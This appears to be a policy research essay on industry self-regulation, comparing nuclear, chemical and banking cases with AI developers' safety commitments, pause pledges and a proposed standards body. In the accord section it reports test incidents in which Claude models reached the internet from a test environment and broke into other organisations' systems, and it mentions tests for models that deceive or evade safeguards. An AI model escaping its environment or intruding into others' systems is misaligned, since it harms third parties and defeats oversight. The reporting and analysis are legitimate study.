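In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investors sold shares in electric utilities generally, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) reports that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since. Although no law required it, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year to inspect one another's plants. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* gives its starting budget as $11 million a year. INPO's first chairman explained the reasoning: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted by Barnett and King from a book by the political scientist Joseph Rees).

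INPO works by peer review. A team of experienced operators, some on loan from other utilities, visits a plant for about two weeks, watches the staff at work and gives the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives hear them at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. INPO can also put pressure on a company's board. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter about the management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

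Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's ordinary insurance, all the other reactor owners have to contribute. The blogger Devanney, who is scathing about the NRC and admires INPO, calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. So a utility can in theory leave INPO, but it could hardly keep running a reactor afterwards.

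INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Critics said the NRC was not very diligent. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants between them had still not made, some of them for problems that the NRC had "resolved" as far back as 1978. Even so, the NRC had the power to close a plant, which an industry association did not.

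Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO a surprising success. It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to INPO, because the NRC was also tightening its rules after the accident. All the utilities also joined at about the same time, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a common problem in studying self-regulation in concentrated industries in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*.

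The utilities also probably gave up little competitive advantage. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so the company with the safest reactor couldn't use its record to take customers from the others. Helping a badly run plant improve took some of a good operator's staff time and made its own future more secure. In Grieco's terms, the well-run utilities had little reason to care whether a weaker one gained more. INPO is therefore good evidence that shared danger can lead companies to open their operations to each other, but weak evidence that companies competing for the same customers would do so.

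### Chemicals: Responsible Care

Chemical companies do compete for customers, and an accident had damaged their reputation too. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

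The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets. Its pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. Members graded themselves once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

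The clean companies had an advantage to lose, because a shared badge made it harder to tell them from careless ones. Yet big, well-known companies were especially likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that a company like Du Pont depends so much on the industry's reputation that it gains from improving it even if others do nothing. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join, as one would expect if they wanted to hide their poor records.

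To test whether membership made a difference, King and Lenox used the emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated normal emissions for a plant of each size and type, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

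The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. But Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, and no faster than they had before the programme began. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. They therefore found only weak evidence that Responsible Care made things worse, and even weaker evidence that it made things better.

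Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought even that was hard to conclude. The version with fixed differences relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, and it used production figures so unreliable that a plant whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution might also have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. So they looked at reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant itself. If political pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join, for example, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, regardless of how much that plant pollutes. Even after this correction, they found in the published version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

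The record on accidents is better than the record on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Their other method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave 0.66, or about 15% assuming the same starting rate. One possible reason accidents have the better record is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a slow cut in emissions costs money and few people notice it.

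In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to critics by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. This apparently didn't help, which suggests that companies grading themselves was not the only problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 plants.

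An auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing pollution even if the company doesn't pollute less. Similarly, if AI developers write their own safety policies and outside auditors check that they follow them, a developer could pass with an undemanding policy.

Responsible Care did benefit its members, however. Barnett and King found that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. A common rule can evidently protect an industry's reputation without changing much of what the industry does. That protection may have been enough for a company that joined to avoid regulation.

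### How AI compares

| | Trade codes | Basel Accord | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 32 countries at first, with two dominant | 12 countries, later over 100 | A few dozen utilities | About 180 companies |
| Price of staying out | Loss of rights under the codes | Risk of losing business in New York and London | Almost no chance of insurance | Loss of association membership |
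| Shared exposure to accidents | Little | High, through loans between banks | Very high | A shared reputation |
| Outside enforcement | Dispute procedures that a party could obstruct | National regulators | A regulator that could close plants | None; compulsory audits from 2005 |
| Result | Disputes over contested terms | More capital, much gaming | Apparent success | No fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |

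Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, especially since several features occur together. Still, the number of parties doesn't seem to determine the outcome, since two dominant parties were enough to deadlock a trade code. The companies that changed most were in nuclear power, where staying out was ruinous and somebody outside the industry could punish them. King and Lenox similarly proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

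There are few frontier AI developers, so each can watch the others closely. They also share some risk, since a serious accident at one could bring much tougher limits on all of them. But customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 could go to a competitor, unlike customers of a nuclear utility. Even fierce rivals don't always profit from each other's disasters, though. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more than the company at fault when Ford or Chrysler recalled its cars.

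The AI industry lacks most of what made INPO effective. AI developers don't insure one another, so an accident at OpenAI costs Google nothing directly. No American regulator has settled powers and published criteria for stopping a model. An industry-run body overseen by a government agency, like the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, would be closer to INPO than to Responsible Care, provided the agency was willing to act.

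The threat that moved Japan could work on a foreign developer that needs American customers. It wouldn't work the same way on a leading American developer, because no other country controls a market that the developer needs as badly as Japanese banks needed New York and London. The US government would have to apply the pressure itself.

AI also lacks an agreed measure. Regulators could calculate a bank's capital ratio, a crude measure, from its accounts, and researchers could show that Responsible Care was weak only because the law made plants report their emissions. Developers don't publish comparable figures on how often their models cause harm or how close they came to failing a test, so outsiders might not be able to tell if an AI programme was similarly weak.

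Japanese banks had about five years to adjust to the Basel Accord, and regulators took 16 years to replace it. Leads in AI are far shorter than either period. With a long transition, today's leader would lose almost nothing, but by the time the rule took effect, another company might be in the lead and the tests might be measuring the wrong things.

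## Which common rules have AI developers signed, and do they keep them?

Since 2023, AI developers have signed five common texts on safety, each at the invitation of a government or the European Commission. Only the EU's code is backed by a law that allows fines. The other four rely on reputation, much as Responsible Care did in its early years. Outsiders checking whether a company has kept its word have to rely mostly on what that company publishes.

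### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed checklist for the eight promises to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. However, a zero means that a company published nothing that counted, and companies have good reasons to keep security details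 from potential thieves, so the scores can't distinguish companies that broke a promise from those that kept it without disclosing how.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published policies in December 2025, so eight of the 20 signers were at least ten months late. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still recommending that two of the signers, Mistral and Z.ai, each publish a full policy.

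### The EU's code

Of the common rules AI developers have signed, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most binding, although signing is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code describes one way to do so. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show the European Commission that they comply. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

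The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is a common evaluation rule in the sense used here. Its signers agree to evaluate their most capable models and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves.

When the Commission published its first list of signers in August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

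Neither company said it objected because a rival would gain. xAI accepted the part about evaluations and rejected the part about copyright, which suggests that it didn't object to testing. Google signed but came closest to complaining about losing ground to rivals when it warned that the code could slow down approvals and expose trade secrets. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since it is easier for a company to cite "legal uncertainty" in public than to say that the code helps its competitors.

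### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no law behind it. Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company agreed to put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
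2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone above.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the guests who didn't sign. The White House may not have asked every guest to sign, so they didn't necessarily refuse.

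The signers gave up very little. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the four promises didn't go much further than frontier developers' earlier ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered evaluators closer access than the accord requires. The third layer has the same weakness as the chemical industry's certificates, because the auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

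Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's most specific wording, the line about models breaking into other systems, to recent disclosures by three of the six signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported test incidents. Alarm over an accident similarly led the nuclear utilities to set up INPO, but the accord creates no organisation.

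The accord does commit the companies to regular meetings on standards, which may matter more than the four layers. The Center for AI Safety points out that competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, and that someone had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly doing so. If courts and officials treat the accord as permission to talk, it removes that obstacle. The signers also accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the measures later. A developer that expects a law may want its existing practice to become the model for it, which would be a reason to sign even if it intended to change nothing.

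Six weeks later, President Macron's government gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

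### Do firmer rules have fewer signers?

If developers avoid rules that bind them, the EU's code should have the fewest signers. Total signer counts don't test this well because each text was open to a different group, and many signers of the EU's code are small companies that will never build a frontier model. It's fairer to compare how many of the seven large developers named at the start (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) signed each text.

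| Text | All company signers | Of the seven | What a signer risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | 6 | Embarrassment |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | 7 | Embarrassment |
| EU code, 2025 | More than two dozen | 5, plus xAI in part | Trouble with a regulator that can fine it |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | 5 | Embarrassment, in front of a president |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | At least 3 | Embarrassment |

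The same number of the seven developers signed the whole EU code as signed the accord, even though only the code is backed by fines. The six signatories in the first row are close to full participation, since the seventh developer, xAI, had announced itself publicly only nine days before the first White House ceremony.

The law behind the code probably explains why it did so well. A company that refused the accord would have been free of its terms, but one that refuses the code is still subject to the AI Act and has a worse relationship with the regulators who enforce it. So, as with Japan's banks and the Basel Accord, a signature is weak evidence that a developer likes the rule.

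The host seems to matter too. Google and Meta signed Trump's text but not Macron's, and Microsoft did the opposite, although both texts are mild. An American company that wants contracts and chip exports from Washington has reasons unrelated to auditing to sign the president's text. With five texts and seven companies, this is only a plausible reading.

None of the five texts is a test of how developers respond to a rule that would make them lose their lead. Under each one, the company decides what counts as too dangerous, so a leading developer could sign all five and still release its next model on schedule.

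### Grades for what the companies do

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best recent attempt to compare the developers' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F, each deciding how much weight to give an indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

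| Company | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Refused |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Safety chapter only |
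| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Signed |

The average score is 1.27, roughly a D+. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, and only Meta's rose. Signing the code is a poor guide to a company's grade. Mistral signed in full and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral has never been near the front of the capability race, so it may have seen less need for elaborate safeguards.

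These grades measure quality, so a company can fully keep a weak promise and still fail. They also partly reflect the institute's preferences. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's questionnaire and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though these are only two of 37 indicators.

The index's written criticisms are more useful than its letter grades because they address whether anyone inside a company could enforce its promises. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the staff group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, the index could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. A promise to stop is worth much less if the people responsible for keeping it are the ones who most want to go ahead.

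The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, some by making the promise depend on competitors. In the METR count used earlier, eight of twelve companies set conditions for stopping development, but that count predates some of these changes, so it now overstates how firm the promises are.

### Promises that depend on rivals

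A conditional commitment is a safety promise that a developer may relax if its rivals don't match it. In Askell and colleagues' terms, it lowers a developer's exposure to cheating by others, which should make companies more willing to make such promises.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined AI developers' published policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for GovAI, a research nonprofit in London. Six of 13 organisations with a policy had wording that allowed, or seemed to allow, assessing risk relative to competitors.

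| Developer | When it may ask less of its own model | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a system of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it | No meaningful rise in overall risk; admit the change publicly; stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |
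| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None in the clause |
| Meta | The catastrophe in question could happen without this particular model | None in the clause |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give as much help | None in the clause |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give as much help | None in the clause |

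Anthropic has since replaced the version in the first row. The last two rows are weaker evidence because Microsoft and Amazon describe how they measure a danger but don't mention relaxing anything in response to a rival.

Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Anthropic could act on a forecast that another developer will cross the threshold, whereas OpenAI must first confirm that it has. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it could still weaken them a lot. If its safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet that condition, though it would also have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

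Under Meta's test, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies used this test and released equally dangerous models in the same week. Neither model would reach the threshold, because the other could do the same harm. Williams and colleagues note that Meta has not made clear how it applies the test in practice.

The argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on yours cost money and protect nobody. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only under conditions that often fail. The terrorist has to know that the less guarded model exists and be able to switch to it easily. Many people would try the best-known chatbot first, so relaxing its safeguards could help someone who would never have found the obscure alternative. The argument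 also requires that a second unguarded model add nothing to the first, but two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone.

For other dangers the argument is weaker still. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, whatever another company's chatbot does. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%. The two models might also make each other worse. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

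A company could also invoke such a clause by mistake. To use it honestly, the company has to assess a rival's model and safeguards, some of which the rival keeps secret. Suppose five developers each judge the other four once a year, and each judgement has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a rival's safeguards too weak. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the year's 20 judgements is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Competitive pressure would probably make companies more likely to err by finding a rival's safeguards too weak, because that allows them to relax their own. Once one company has relaxed its safeguards by mistake, the others can correctly cite that as a reason to relax theirs.

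Even if risk were measured perfectly, total risk could still rise slowly, because each company may accept a small increase and the increases compound. If six developers in turn each accepted a 5% increase, the total would rise by 34%, though no single decision would have looked reckless. Williams and colleagues think both the sudden collapse and this gradual rise are plausible if no public body monitors the total.

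A company that relaxes its safeguards takes a legal risk. It would find it hard to tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had once recognised the danger and guarded against it. Arguing that a competitor would have caused the harm anyway might not work either. Williams and colleagues compare this with cases where a worker gets cancer after working in several asbestos mines, in which some courts hold every mine liable even though exposure at the others would have been enough to cause the cancer. The EU's code seems to let signers compare themselves with open-weight models when they decide how well to protect against theft, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

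By the summer of 2026, developers had applied the same condition to pausing development. Within a few days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depended on several well-funded companies in the United States, China and other countries stopping at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. Nobody said what would trigger the pause or end it. The blog Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge, because one of the companies it depended on would never stop.

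That is too dismissive, since "I will if you will" can hold an agreement together in models of repeated competition. But it works there because each player also cooperates in the first round. If they all waited for the others, none of them would cooperate.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had once gone further than this. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. If the company's models advanced faster than its protections, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise didn't depend on what rivals were doing. Other developers wrote similar policies, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits these policies with providing a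 foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy without the promise to pause. The company said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company's explanation to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

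Anthropic said openly that its position relative to other developers had decided the matter. It said it cared about that position because a careful company that falls behind can no longer influence the others. But a company worried only about revenue would have made the same decision and could have given the same explanation, so the events of February don't show which motive Anthropic had.

The new policy recommends safety measures for every developer, and separately commits Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders review. An appendix deals with competitors. TIME reported in February that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. This condition reverses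 the usual fear about relative gains, because the company in the lead is the one that must hold back. Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions are met, and the promise to delay doesn't apply if they decide that either is not.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He is right about the text, which from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was about to cross a threshold. But many readers had taken the policy as a binding promise, and Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

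Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop by default and would have needed to argue publicly for an exception, whereas under the new one it continues by default and someone has to argue for stopping.

Anthropic has also been changing the policy more often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Most of those revisions may be minor, but a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's restraint would have to reread the terms every few weeks. California's law wouldn't help much, because Anthropic's more ambitious aims are in this policy, not in the separate framework that, as Zvi notes, it wrote to satisfy the law.

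### The six-week delay

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading model typically stays first on Epoch AI's index for only seven weeks.

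Anthropic also held back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved, and it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026, from February to June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. The company began holding the model back in the same month that it deleted its promise to pause, so it was restraining itself while giving up its obligation to do so.

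The November delay is open to question. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

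The same critic provides the best evidence that the delay is real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, which is a stronger check than anything in the accord or the Paris Call. The filing date also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before presenting it as an example to the industry.

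Even a real delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose illustration Gan used, ran the six-week delay through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two or three days later, or 5–7% of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

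The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new AI model and holds up the feedback from one to the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60–90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians of very wide ranges, and nobody has been able to test the model's assumptions about feedback.

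| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

If Anthropic's next model comes out six weeks late, the company may lose most of the time a leading developer typically spends in first place, while the danger it worries about arrives only a few days later. A lone developer faces this problem in Gan's model. A comment under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic's competitive loss may have been smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, both companies slowed down without an agreement to do so.

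A developer that cares about its lead can accept a delay of known length much more easily than an open-ended pause, which helps reconcile Anthropic's decisions of February and November. In February, it refused to commit in advance to a pause of unknown length that would start whenever its safeguards fell behind. In November, it accepted a delay of roughly known length, when it could estimate how close its rivals were. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

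Anthropic's conduct therefore counts against the claim that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible, which is roughly what the company had argued in February. It also suggests a limit to that restraint, because each time Anthropic chose to hold back in 2026, it decided how long to wait and when its safeguards were good enough to proceed. A common rule with a shared threshold would take both decisions away from the company.

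## Why did some developers back a common standards body and others oppose it?

Someone has to set a shared threshold and run the tests. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that a new American standards body do both, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded to the related call for a slowdown by saying that companies could make AI safe without slowing down. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, suspected the leading companies of trying to shut out challengers.

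### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wanted the body to classify a model as "Frontier-class" by its scores on benchmarks, and to update those benchmarks as models improved. At first, developers would submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Voluntary review would delay a release by a few weeks, but compulsory review could keep a model off the American market permanently. A developer that joins during the voluntary stage is therefore also helping to build the compulsory system.

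The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body's own staff would write new ones and keep them secret, so companies couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted a mostly independent board and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. He called that summer's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models a "wake-up call".

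His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such bodies work. Membership is compulsory, the industry funds them, and a government agency, which for FINRA is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can direct them or veto what they do. FINRA's rules have the force of law for its members, who can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

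Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same powers, but Thomas doubts that it would let the agency pay enough to hire good AI engineers, who cost roughly $1 million a year each. A technical staff of 50 would cost $50 million a year. Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that it did not depend on any one developer.

Rival executives including Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the Hassabis plan, according to Axios, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

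### How the plan lost its supervisor

Officials in Washington seemed receptive at first. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework in early June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Google followed with a plan modeled on FINRA. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days after the Hassabis essay that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a frontier AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it.

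Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies then decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had specified what the body could do to a member that broke the rules.

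Accounts differ on when the standards body should open. Hassabis had wanted it in operation before the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information gave the target as the end of the year or early 2027. The name was still tentative, and the working group was considering candidates for chief executive. None of these reports describes a body that has started to test models.

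Without a supervisor, the authority would resemble FINRA much less than its founders suggest. It could not make Meta join, and a member that disliked a decision could presumably leave. In that respect it would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Thomas also thinks that an industry body has little reason to keep improving its rules once it has written an acceptable set. He proposes a supervisor that could demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the industry's answer is poor. Under the September plan, only the prospect of new legislation could press the authority to improve its rules.

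### Why the backers want to act together

A company that slows down alone gives up its position and may not make anyone much safer. Anthropic argued in an essay on self-improving AI that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. Felstead (2026) agrees in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

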